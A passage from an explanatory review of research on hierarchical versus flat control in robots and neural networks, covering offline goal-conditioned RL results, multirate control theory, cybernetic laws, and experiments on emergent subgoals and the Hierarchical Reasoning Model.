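The first term makes the policy copy recorded actions, and its weight, $u = e^{\alpha A(s,a,g)}$, is larger for actions that lead towards the goal. In the second term, which has weight $v = e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}$, $D$ measures how far the final policy's choices differ from those the short-horizon policy would make on the way to the waypoint. In both weights, $A$ measures how much the action or waypoint improves the agent's prospects of reaching the goal, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the weights depend on $A$. With $\beta = 3$, a waypoint with $A = 0.5$ has a weight of about 4.5, and one with $A = -0.5$ has a weight of about 0.22.

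Suppose the robot's goal is the customer's door and a recorded route crosses the bridge. The bridge gets a high weight because it is on the way, so the final policy learns to head for the door by steering the way the short-horizon policy does when it heads for the bridge. After enough examples, the final policy no longer needs the bridge as an input. When the goal is distant, single actions hardly differ in value, so the policy learns mostly from the second term.

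The table gives success rates for six of the 20 datasets. The second column shows the best result among the five earlier flat methods in Zhou and Kao's comparison.

| Task | Best earlier flat method | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| Ant in a giant maze | 16% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm moving two cubes | 40% | 6% | 40% |
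| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 51% | 38% | 63% |
| Ant in a giant maze, from images | 47% | 6% | 10% |

SAW was the best method or within three points of it on 19 of the 20 datasets. The exception, in the last row, doesn't fit Zhou and Kao's general claim that SAW matches or beats every alternative. They report that value learning broke down on that dataset for both HIQL and SAW.

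The table also includes another flat method that reached 83% in the same large maze without subgoals, so much of the original gap came from choosing a baseline that scored 16%. HIQL's advantage over flat methods is clearer in the giant mazes, but it did worse than the best flat method with the robot arm.

Newer papers still report large benefits from hierarchy. In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026), three flat methods failed almost completely in two giant mazes. Its hierarchical method reached 33% with the humanoid, close to the 35% that Zhou and Kao report for SAW, a different flat method. *HorizonFlow* (2026) tested a route planner with a controller in nine navigation environments. Removing the hierarchy reduced success more than replacing the controller with a simpler one, though the flat version had only three training runs and the others had eight. These results show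 that some flat methods fail over long distances, but they don't contradict the SAW result.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, give another reason to train on nearby goals. They gave policies a perfect planner that always supplied a subgoal at the same short distance. Policies trained on more distant goals were worse at reaching these subgoals. The decline was severe for policies that only imitated the recordings and milder for those that also learned values.

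Their explanation is that a distant goal reveals less about the next action. A robot arm can put three objects in place in six different orders, so the final arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. The arrangement after one move does. Under standard assumptions about the recordings, the information that a future state gives about the present action can never increase with distance:

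$$I(A_t;\,S_{t+k}\mid S_t)\;\ge\; I(A_t;\,S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)\qquad\text{for } k' > k$$

A network that trains on many distant goals therefore becomes less sensitive to goals in general, including near ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao again use a short-horizon teacher to correct this. The final policy also copies how strongly the teacher's actions respond to changes in its inputs, which improved results across a suite of 16 environments. Two of the three researchers developed SAW, so the work isn't an independent test of it.

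SAW therefore divides the agent during training but not afterward. Training uses a separate short-horizon policy, which an engineer can then delete. This policy is more like a controller than a manager, since it only learns to reach nearby states. The recordings supply the waypoints and a formula weights them, so no component has to learn to propose subgoals.

This works less well if the recordings contain only poor routes to nearby places. Zhou and Kao expect a manager that can generate new subgoals to have an advantage then. But a manager can also generate bad subgoals, and *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that a separate controller will follow them anyway because it no longer has access to the final goal.

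A separate manager may also help when the task changes. Klissarov and colleagues list transfer to new situations among the main benefits of hierarchy. If the delivery company also starts collecting parcels, an engineer could keep the robot's controller and retrain only the manager. With a flat policy, the engineer would have to retrain the whole network, and might want to keep the short-horizon teacher after all.

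## Do limits on speed and computation force separate layers?

A robot that has finished learning still has to act in time. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot travels 1.5 metres during one second of deliberation but only 1.5 centimetres during a 10-millisecond reflex. If a child steps out a metre ahead, the robot reaches the child before it finishes deliberating. The robot therefore needs some quick way of choosing actions. This doesn't show that it needs a manager, and sometimes it doesn't even need a second, slower part.

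### A slow plan and a fast tracker

Engineers usually handle the problem with multirate control, in which different parts of a system update at different rates. Perhaps once every two seconds, a planner works out a reference path, which gives the robot's intended position at each moment. Many times a second, a feedback loop compares the robot's actual position with the path and steers to reduce the difference. The planner saves time by using a crude model of the robot, such as a point that can move in any direction.

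A real robot can't follow such a path exactly. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate in advance the largest possible gap between the planned path and the robot's actual one, for systems with linear dynamics. If the gap is at most 20 centimetres, the planner can keep its path at least 20 centimetres from every wall and otherwise ignore how the robot steers. In typical applications, this maximum gap is proportional to the largest command the planner may issue, so halving the limit on commands halves the margin. When the researchers applied the method to a robot in a maze, the robot tracked the path more precisely if the fast loop ran at a higher rate.

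The fast loop also has to be fast relative to the planner. Suppose the robot is a distance $x$ to one side of its path. An outer loop asks for a sideways speed of $-x/T$, which would close the gap with time constant $T$. An inner loop brings the actual sideways speed to the requested one with time constant $\tau$. Together they give

$$\tau\,\ddot{x} + \dot{x} + \frac{x}{T} = 0$$

The robot reaches the path without crossing it only if $T$ is at least $4\tau$. If it starts from rest one metre off the path, it overshoots by 16 centimetres when the loops are equally fast and by 44 centimetres when the inner loop is four times slower than the outer one. It overshoots because it still has the sideways speed that the outer loop commanded earlier. A further lag, for instance in the sensors, can make the swings grow instead of dying out. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control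 Architectures* (2024) recommends an inner loop at least five times faster than the outer one.

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, prove a related condition for avoiding collisions. Suppose the upper layer lets the robot approach an obstacle at no more than $\alpha$ times the remaining distance per second, and the lower layer shrinks any error in speed at rate $\lambda$. In the simplest case, a robot with an initial speed error $e$ stays safe if $\lambda > \alpha$ and it starts at least $e/(\lambda-\alpha)$ from the obstacle. With $\alpha = 1$ and an error of 0.4 metres per second, that minimum distance is 10 centimetres for $\lambda = 5$ but 4 metres for $\lambda = 1.1$.

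However, loops can be stable without running at different speeds. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) adds a term to the inner loop that accounts for how quickly its target is changing. With this term, the robot in the steering example never crosses the path, whatever the value of $\tau$. Stability is therefore a reason to separate the timescales only if the inner loop can't compensate for changes in its target this way.

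### Fast nerves and accurate nerves

Animals face limits in their wiring as well as in their computing. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which are slower but together carry more information. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) give the eye as an example in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*. The nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fibres and helps the eyes correct for head movements within about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and tracking a moving object by sight takes about 100 milliseconds.

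You can see the difference by holding your head still and moving your hand from side to side. The hand starts to blur at one or two movements a second. If you keep your hand still and shake your head instead, the hand starts to blur only above about 20 movements a second.

In Nakahira and colleagues' model, a nerve with delay $d$ carries $b = cd$ bits per time step, where $c$ depends on the nerve's size. If a disturbance can push the rider off course by at most one unit per step, no controller can guarantee a worst-case error below

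$$\max(0, d) + \frac{1}{2^{b}-1}$$

Other delays add to $d$, and advance warning reduces it. The left-hand term is the error that builds up before a correction arrives, and the right-hand term comes from the correction's limited precision.

To test the model, four people used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. Some trials had only bumps, which a motor produced by pushing the wheel for half a second. Others had only turns, which people could see ahead of time, and others had both. The error in trials with both correlated with the sum of the errors from the separate trials (r = 0.57) and didn't differ significantly from that sum. This suggests that people correct for bumps and turns fairly independently, but the evidence is modest because there were only four participants.

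The benefit of combining a fast loop with an accurate one is a result from the model, not from the experiment. The table assumes that bumps come without warning, turns are visible well in advance, and both are equally large. The top two rows follow the paper's comparison between two nerves with the same delay and two with different delays. The bottom two extend the model to one large nerve and to an unequal division of the same total resources.

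| Nerves | Delays, in steps | Error from bumps | Error from turns | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of equal size, same delay | 5 and 5 | 7.41 | 2.41 | 9.83 |
| Two of equal size, different delays | 4 and 50 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 7.16 |
| One of their combined size | 4 | 5.35 | 1.35 | 6.70 |
| Two, with three quarters of the resources for bumps | 3 and 50 | 5.73 | 0.21 | 5.95 |

Using different delays reduces the error by 27% compared with the best shared delay. But a single nerve of the combined size has a slightly lower error, and two loops have a lower error than the single nerve only if the fast loop gets a larger share of the resources. (Each total uses a whole number of steps for the fast delay.) *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) suggests that the speed and accuracy the biking task seems to require make non-layered solutions infeasible. In this simple model, however,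 one loop still works, though less well than a well-chosen pair.

The model also has no manager. Matni and colleagues point out that in the optimal case, the motor commands from the two loops are added together. The planning loop responds to the trail and the reflex loop responds to bumps, and neither sets goals for the other or overrides it.

### Three layers from one problem

Matni and colleagues show how an engineer can derive a more familiar hierarchy from the single problem of finding a policy that achieves a goal safely given the robot's physics. In their example, a robot has to visit a small circle in the middle of a floor and then go to a corner.

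1. The top layer divides the floor into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and chooses which squares to visit. It assumes that the robot can move between neighbouring squares.
2. The middle layer plans a path through those squares, using a simplified model of the robot's motion.
3. The bottom layer steers the real robot along the path as closely as it can.

The engineer makes each split by adding a second copy of a variable, such as a planned position alongside the actual one. As long as the two have to match, the new problem is equivalent to the original. Dropping that requirement lets each layer solve an easier problem, but the planned and actual positions may then differ, so the planner needs a safety margin.

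The derivation shows how layers make a hard problem manageable, but it doesn't show why there must be three of them. Matni and colleagues call their choices "by no means unique" and say there is no quantitative method yet for deciding how many layers to use. They still regard layering as the best, and arguably the only, practical way to control robots.

In one of the supporting experiments, a four-legged robot had to walk on stepping stones. With a safety rule in both the planning layer and the fast layer, it missed no stones in 140 steps. There were 5 failures with the rule only in the fast layer and 6 with it only in the planning layer. This is a good reason to put safety checks at both speeds, but every version had both layers, so the experiment didn't compare layers with a single controller.

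Later work has mostly improved the connection between layers. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024) trains the planner and the tracker together instead of starting with a finished tracker. *Layered Control of Partially Observed Stochastic Systems* (2026) calculates in advance how closely the lower layer can follow the upper one when sensors are noisy and incomplete. Such guarantees limit what an engineer loses by splitting a controller, but they don't show that an undivided controller would fail. Stamouli and colleagues mention alternatives without explicit layers.

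### Two laws of regulation

Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, animals and societies, has produced more general claims. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which states that a regulator needs enough different responses to cope with the disturbances it faces. Suppose a robot faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has 3 responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. At most 3 disturbances can share an outcome, one for each response, so there will be at least 4 possible outcomes whatever rule the robot follows.

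The proof is sound, but its assumption often fails. Braking stops the robot safely whether a dog, a child or a bicycle is ahead, so one response can deal with many disturbances. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and argues that treating it as a general truth can make designers overlook good options.

The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin extended Ashby's law to regulators that don't always know the right response. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* gives his version:

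$$H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R\mid D) - H(R) - K$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $E$ is the outcome, $D$ is the disturbance and $R$ is the response. The term $H(R\mid D)$ is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known, and $K$ is passive protection, such as a rubber bumper. Consider a robot with no bumper that faces 12 equally likely disturbances and uses 3 responses equally often. If the disturbance fully determines its response, the robot can reduce uncertainty about the outcome from 3.58 bits to 2 bits at best. If it responds at random, the lower bound stays at 3.58 bits.

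These results set requirements for how much a regulator must be able to do, and a flat policy can meet those requirements as well as a layered one. Only Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy involves layers. Under this law, as Joslyn (1993) states it in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, weaker and more uncertain regulators need more hierarchy to achieve the same result.

Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* explains the idea with stacked control loops, in which each loop sets the goal of the one below. If one loop removes half of a disturbance and each further loop removes half of what remains, three loops leave an eighth. But a single loop that removes seven eighths leaves the same amount. The calculation also assumes that each new loop removes the same fraction of what the others leave, and Principia Cybernetica notes that adding levels also has a downside for regulation.

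*The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) uses an extension of Ashby's theory to examine the conditions for social classes and social hierarchy. Because the law was developed for societies, it is at most an analogy for a robot, and it doesn't give a number of layers. Even if it applied directly, better individual regulators would need less hierarchy.

### Layers without a central planner

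In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, which has layers but no central planner. Many robots at the time followed a fixed sequence of sensing their surroundings, building a model, making a plan and then acting. Brooks instead built up a robot's abilities in layers that run in parallel. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above that heads for distant places. A higher layer can block or replace some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layer otherwise keeps working.

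If the delivery robot worked like this, it would keep avoiding pedestrians even while a higher layer was stuck on a difficult route. An engineer could also test obstacle avoidance before adding anything else. Brooks's design shows that quick reactions don't have to wait for a planner, and that a robot can have several layers without one of them holding the overall goal and assigning tasks to the rest.

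It is weaker evidence against managers in general, because higher layers still change what lower ones do. An engineer could remove the layer that steers toward distant places and keep obstacle avoidance, much as one could remove a manager. The delivery robot also needs something to store the six o'clock deadline and compare the bridge with other crossings. A layer that did this and redirected the others accordingly would in effect be a manager.

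### A fast path beside a slow one

The delivery robot could keep steering during the two seconds it needs to work out a route if it had a second processor or scheduled both tasks better on the first. In every 50-millisecond steering interval, one processor could spend 5 milliseconds on steering and 45 on the route, then save its unfinished work. The route would take 45 intervals, or 2.25 seconds, and the robot wouldn't miss any steering corrections. The objection that one reasoning engine is too slow applies only if it has to finish each calculation before the robot can move.

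A neural network can also have early exits, which are extra outputs partway through its sequence of calculations. If each stage takes 5 milliseconds, an exit after two stages could supply a steering command within 10 milliseconds, while the final output after 400 stages could supply a route. The network would still have to process new observations in its early stages while the later ones worked on the route. The later stages would amount to a separate manager inside one network if they set a subgoal for the early exit and an engineer could delete them without affecting steering, but not if they only produced a better steering command.

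Another solution is to do the slow computation in advance. Matni and colleagues note that a feedback rule can take a lot of computation to design but very little to use. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proposes computing for one to three years before deployment to build a database that a faster layer can use. Practice may do something similar for people. In Nakahira and colleagues' example, beginners think about when to release a ball, while skilled throwers rely on fast control of finger force.

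Whether a system can do the whole job in the time it has for each steering decision depends on how much can change. For a town with 5,000 junctions, a table of the best next turn from every junction to every other has 25 million entries. At one byte each, it takes up only 25 megabytes, and looking up a turn takes almost no time. But if the town has 10,000 streets and any three of them may be closed, storing a table for every case would take about 4 million terabytes. A trained network could store much of this more compactly, because similar closures require similar detours, but it might choose badly when a closure is unlike any in its training. Being able to work out a new route then helps, even if it is slow. With a processor 200 times faster, though, the two-second calculation would take 10 milliseconds and fit into a single steering decision.

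A slow route calculation could run as a separate component, at its own update rate, without the power to set goals or override actions. It could update a map of recommended turns, as a navigation app does, while the steering policy stores the goal and the deadline and decides whether to follow the recommendations.

A fast controller can still plan for the long run. A steering rule worked out in advance can take the whole delivery into account and still produce a command in 10 milliseconds. *Hierarchical Decentralized Stochastic Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kaza, Anantharaman and Meshram, 2025) studies a slow global controller that sets budgets for several fast local ones. It compares a version in which all the controllers maximise long-run reward with one in which the local controllers maximise reward only over limited episodes. The best policies can differ even though the reward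 functions are identical, but Kaza and colleagues also give conditions under which the two versions agree. If a designer shortens a fast controller's horizon as well as its computing time, the layers may therefore conflict because of the shorter horizon rather than the speed.

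## Do trained networks form the two levels on their own?

Trained networks largely form the two levels on their own. A network trained only to produce the next action often learns to represent subgoals that stay the same for many steps, and researchers can redirect the network by altering these subgoals. The subgoals give the network a functional hierarchy, but in experiments so far, researchers have had to add a separate manager or build one in. Even a slow module designed as a planner may end up serving a different function.

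### Coffee, tea and sugar

Psychologists have often explained routines such as making coffee with schemas, which are stored units for tasks and their parts. A "make coffee" schema activates an "add sugar" schema, which in turn activates "tear open the packet". In *Doing without schema hierarchies* (2004), Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a single recurrent network to make coffee and tea without such units. A recurrent network feeds its internal activity at one step back into the next, so it can retain information about earlier steps. At each step, this network received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, then produced one small action, such as picking something up, pouring it or looking at something else.

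Adding sugar is the hard part because the movements are the same for both drinks, but afterwards the tea is ready to drink, while the coffee may still need cream. The network therefore has to keep track of which drink it is making throughout the sugar routine, even though this doesn't affect its movements there. It learned to do this with a single pattern of activity that represented both the current movement and the drink, without a unit for "coffee" or "add sugar".

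Botvinick and Plaut then disturbed this activity with random noise. A little noise produced slips like those of absent-minded people, such as skipping a subtask, repeating one or putting cream in the tea. The slips tended to come where one subtask ended and another began. Within a subtask, the objects in view mostly determine the next movement, but at the end of one, the network has to rely on its memory. With more noise, the behaviour broke into fragments and came to resemble that of patients with action disorganization syndrome, who make many mistakes in everyday tasks after brain damage.

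A less obvious prediction of the network was that an interruption in the middle of a subtask would do more harm than one at its end. Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma confirmed this in 2005 by interrupting people making coffee.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, who had built a model with explicit schemas and goals, replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006). They compared the two models, ran further simulations and concluded that a recurrent network of this kind could not explain how flexible people are. For example, someone whose goal is to sweeten a drink can use either a packet of sugar or a sugar bowl. A model with an explicit goal can make the same substitution, but a network that has only learned sequences may need to have seen that substitution before. Cooper and Shallice held that schemas and goals must be organised hierarchically and must cause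 behaviour.

The coffee network shows that one undivided network can produce a routine with several levels. But Botvinick and Plaut made their claim about routine behaviour, and the objection to it is strongest for new combinations of familiar routines. To test that objection, researchers have to give a network a sequence of subtasks it has never seen.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

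Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their networks learned from recordings of expert programs that visited coloured squares in a set order while avoiding walls and squares of the wrong colour. The expert moved around a 7-by-7 grid in one version and controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant in the other. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the expert's current subgoal. The networks learned to predict the expert's next action and, usually as a secondary task, its next observation.

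Training a network to predict actions rewards it for inferring subgoals. Suppose a network learns to predict the delivery robot's steering from recordings of past afternoons. Its predictions in the market square will be more accurate if it has inferred from the earlier turns whether the robot is heading for the bridge or the charger.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for subgoals using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. In the grid world, a subgoal was one of four pairs of colours to visit one after the other. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of a six-layer network, while guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. The probes gave the right subgoal a higher probability as the expert got further along. Some early uncertainty is unavoidable, because the first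 few steps towards red may be the same as the first few towards green.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Kobayashi and colleagues intervened as well. The layers of these networks pass along a list of 256 numbers, known as the residual stream. For each subgoal, the researchers trained a matrix $U$ that changes this list at one layer and leaves the rest of the network alone:

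$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

With the matrix for blue switched on, the network steers to the blue square and chooses each movement itself. Switching on a matrix worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in the last layers. The later layers seem to turn the subgoal into a movement, so a change made there comes too late.

The researchers then tested the network on a new course with six subgoals. The courses in the grid-world recordings had three, and none of the new course's five transitions between subgoals had occurred in them. The network still completed the new course with a high success rate when the researchers switched the matrices on in the right order.

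This partly answers Cooper and Shallice, since the network could carry out familiar subtasks in an order it had never seen. But the researchers chose the order and decided when to switch from one matrix to the next, so they were doing the manager's job. Nobody built the subgoals into the network, but it learned them by predicting the actions of experts who had followed courses made up of separate legs.

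### A part that learns to choose the subgoals

Kobayashi and colleagues next had a second network, the metacontroller, take over their role. They froze the original network's parameters and attached the metacontroller to its middle layer. At each step, the metacontroller does the following.

1. It reads the original network's activity.
2. It proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers that stands for a steering matrix.
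3. A switching unit sets $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, which determines how far the new code replaces the old one: $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$.
4. It converts the resulting code into a matrix and applies that matrix to the original network.

The old subgoal stays active when $\beta_t$ is close to 0, and a new one replaces it when $\beta_t$ is close to 1. The switching unit therefore acts as a termination condition.

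The metacontroller was trained to help the frozen network predict the recorded actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. During this stage, it also received the rest of each recording, because an expert's destination often becomes clear only later. It received no labels for when the subgoals changed, but $\beta_t$ still settled near 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

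The codes also had a modest effect outside the situations where they had first appeared. With a "go to blue" code inserted at step 30, the ant reached the blue square in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without it. A suitable code also raised success from 10% to 24% on a colour-to-colour transition that never occurred in the recordings.

The last stage was to learn the new course from a single reward, given only after the whole course was complete. A new network learned to choose a code whenever the switching unit triggered a change, this time without information about the future, while everything else stayed frozen. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this arrangement with several others, running each 30 times.

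| What learned from the reward | Result on the new course |
|---|---|
| A manager that picks a new code only when the switching unit calls for one | High success rate |
| A manager that picks a new code at every step | Many early successes, but failed to learn from them |
| A manager on top of a network that had trained together with its metacontroller | Close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for finding subtasks in recordings | Close to zero |
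| The original network, choosing single actions | Failed to learn |

For the ant, success is relative to an expert that itself completed only 70% of such courses.

The original network failed because it kept reproducing the sequences in its recordings. By random variation, it would complete the new course and earn a reward about once in a million attempts. A manager that picked one of the four subgoals at random at each of six stages, with a controller that never made mistakes, would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, or about 244 times in a million.

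However, better exploration wasn't enough. The manager that switched at every step also began with a high success rate, but it couldn't learn which of its many choices had earned the reward. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments with a simulated ant, a flat agent could learn the behaviour once it had good examples, but in this case the number of decisions between an action and its reward seems to have mattered more than exploration.

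Freezing the original network was also important. When it trained together with the metacontroller, the pair usually settled on a single switch at the very start, so one code covered the whole course, much as a single option can take over in option-critic. Apparently, the metacontroller relied on subgoals that the network had formed during prediction, and joint training destroyed or bypassed them. The metacontroller also needed cleaner recordings than the original network, which formed usable subgoals even from experts that sometimes moved at random. As the recordings became noisier, the metacontroller got worse at finding those subgoals.

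These results partly support both sides of the coffee dispute. The original network formed subgoals without schemas, as Botvinick and Plaut would expect. But it needed a separate manager to learn a new sequence from a rare reward, and that manager explicitly represents the kind of goals Cooper and Shallice thought necessary.

But the experiment shows a need for a manager only during learning, and only in comparison with the methods that Kobayashi and colleagues tried. They did not test Nachum and colleagues' flat exploration methods or try to copy the finished behaviour into a flat policy. They also advise caution about the size of the advantage, since the tasks were small and built out of subgoals from the start.

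### Plans inside game-playing networks

Networks can also form plans when they have no expert to imitate. Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game, but it had recurrent layers that could run several times before each move.

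For each square of the board, Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these readings trace a route for the player and for each box. The routes became more complete as the network kept computing, and they seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

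For the causal test, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. When they added the probes' directions to the network's activity so that it represented a plan to take the long route, the agent usually took it. This is direct evidence that one network uses its information about the world to plan, which the theorems on the agent structure problem couldn't show for an agent.

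Other game-playing networks have given similar results. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a Sokoban network sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it more time to compute. The network had learned when to take this extra time, with no separate manager to decide. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) found information about the best move two turns ahead inside a strong chess network, and altering that information changed the network's current move.

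In each case, the same layers produce both the plan and the next move. Nobody has yet found a manager in these networks that could be removed while leaving working controllers. The plan might still be a kind of upper level, because it can stay in effect over many moves.

Language models also represent hierarchies, but this is weaker evidence about how they control their behaviour. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to find paths through small trees of numbered points. The researchers could read from the models' activity how far apart two points were and how deep each was in the tree. When they removed the few directions that carried this information, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the same number of the most prominent directions in the models' activity.

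The effect was weaker but still present in mathematical word problems. For one reasoning model, removing these directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 2.75. So the models seem to use their representation of the tree. But the hierarchy is in the problem, and a model could use it without having a slow part that directs a fast one.

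### A network with a built-in slow module

Instead of waiting for two levels to form, a designer can build them in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, did this with a small network for solving puzzles, HRM for short. A fast module updates its state $z_L$ at every step of the calculation. A slow module updates its state $z_H$ only once every $T$ steps, using what the fast module has worked out by then:

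$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \ \text{ at every step}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \ \text{ every } T \text{ steps}$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle. The network reads its answer from the slow state, and it can repeat the whole process several times to improve the answer.

Wang and colleagues intended the slow module for abstract planning and the fast one for detailed computation. They also split the two because an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle into a fixed state after a few steps, and further steps then change nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast one a new context, so its state starts changing again.

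With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, HRM solved very hard Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest paths through 30-by-30 mazes almost perfectly. It also scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, where the much larger language model o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

HRM uses its two speeds to calculate one answer to a puzzle that doesn't change while it works, so it doesn't need to maintain a goal across a series of actions in the world. Experiments with HRM can test whether a slow module helps a network reason, but helping with reasoning is only part of what a manager would do for an agent.

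Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by removing the slow module. The original HRM has four layers in each module, so they gave their version a single fast module with eight layers. It did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, had already found that replacing HRM with an ordinary network gave about the same performance.

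Repetition seems to matter. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. The networks that worked on the same puzzle repeatedly kept improving through 16 rounds, while the two that didn't still got more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. One of the networks that repeated its work had a single state, and it solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

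### A case where two speeds seemed essential

Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, reached what looks like the opposite result with language models. The paper compares a model that has a fast and a slow module with a flat model that applies a single block of layers repeatedly, each with about 1.2 billion parameters. The table gives each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would carry the same uncertainty.

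| Model | Parameters | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow modules | 1,229 million | 4.18 | 65 |
| One repeated block | 1,218 million | 7.58 | about 1,950 |
| One repeated block, smaller | 474 million | 6.40 | about 600 |
| Four ordinary layers, no repetition | 1,280 million | 4.56 | 96 |

The gap between the first two rows is very large, and it persisted when Han varied the flat model's settings. Han takes this as evidence that repetition works because of the hierarchy.

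Other results in the same paper suggest that the flat model may have done worse because it failed to train properly. It got worse when Han made it bigger, which is more typical of failed training than of a missing part. Its gradients, the signals used to adjust a network during training, also jumped sharply early on, though Han argues that these jumps don't explain the gap. And an ordinary network with four separate layers came close to the two-speed model, even though it has no slow module either. The two-speed model was ahead by 0.24 when each network was tuned separately, but the ordinary network was ahead by 0.20 with the settings of a further experiment, which Han had not tuned for each model.

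Han also varied how often the slow module updates. The model did best, with a loss of 4.08, when the slow module updated at every step, like the fast one. The usual version, which updates the slow module every three steps, had a loss of 4.20. The comparison isn't clean, because the number of steps also changed and the training signal reached a larger share of them. Still, if the module works best when it isn't slow, the difference in speed can't be what makes it useful. A second set of parameters may help by itself, and so may the gates that limit how much each step can change the model's state.

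### What happens when the slow module is switched off

Rodrigues and Kang interfered with the two states of a trained HRM to find out what each one does. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Setting it to zero throughout the calculation lowered the share of correct squares by 19.3 points. Freezing it after the first round lowered the share by 9.1 points, whereas freezing the fast state made almost no difference. When they copied in the slow state from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the digits printed in the original.

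The roles were different in mazes. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze at any point from the fifth round onward cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last round. The fast state therefore held the route while the network worked on it, and the slow state mattered mostly for giving the answer. "Planner" would be a roughly accurate name for the slow module in Sudoku, but not in mazes.

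Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes on both states. The probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a square broke a Sudoku rule. But removing the directions the probes relied on did no more damage than removing random ones. This differs from what Dawes and colleagues found in language models, and it is a reason not to infer a network's method from what a probe can detect.

Switching off a part of a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether the task requires such a part. If an engineer trains the delivery robot with a manager and then cuts the connection between the manager and the controller, the robot will probably stand still at the depot, because its controller has only learned to follow subgoals. That failure wouldn't rule out training a robot to deliver without a manager.

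In Han's experiment, holding the slow module at its starting state raised the loss of a trained twelve-step model from 4.31 to 8.31. Han concluded that the two-speed hierarchy is essential and that a flat structure can't replicate what it does. But the flat model trained without a slow module had a lower loss than 8.31, and the four-layer network's loss was far lower. Much of the increase must therefore come from disabling a module that the model had learned to depend on.

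Some of the effect may also arise because Han switched off the slow module by freezing it at its starting state. In the twelve-step model, that state is five to eight times as large as the states that normally replace it. The fast module usually receives the starting state for only three steps, but with the slow module frozen, it received that state for all twelve. The model also mixes the slow state directly into its output.

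To test whether a slow module is necessary, researchers have to train networks with and without one from the start and give both a fair chance to learn. Rodrigues and Kang came close to this on Sudoku, and the single-state network did slightly better.

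## Do robots and language-model agents do better with a manager?

People who build robots and language-model agents usually add a manager to a finished model and measure what changes, instead of training agents with and without one from the start. In these comparisons, a manager clearly helps a robot whose controller was trained mainly on short tasks. It also helps language-model agents when several workers can gather information in parallel, but it can halve their success rate when each step depends on the one before.

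### A language model in charge of a robot

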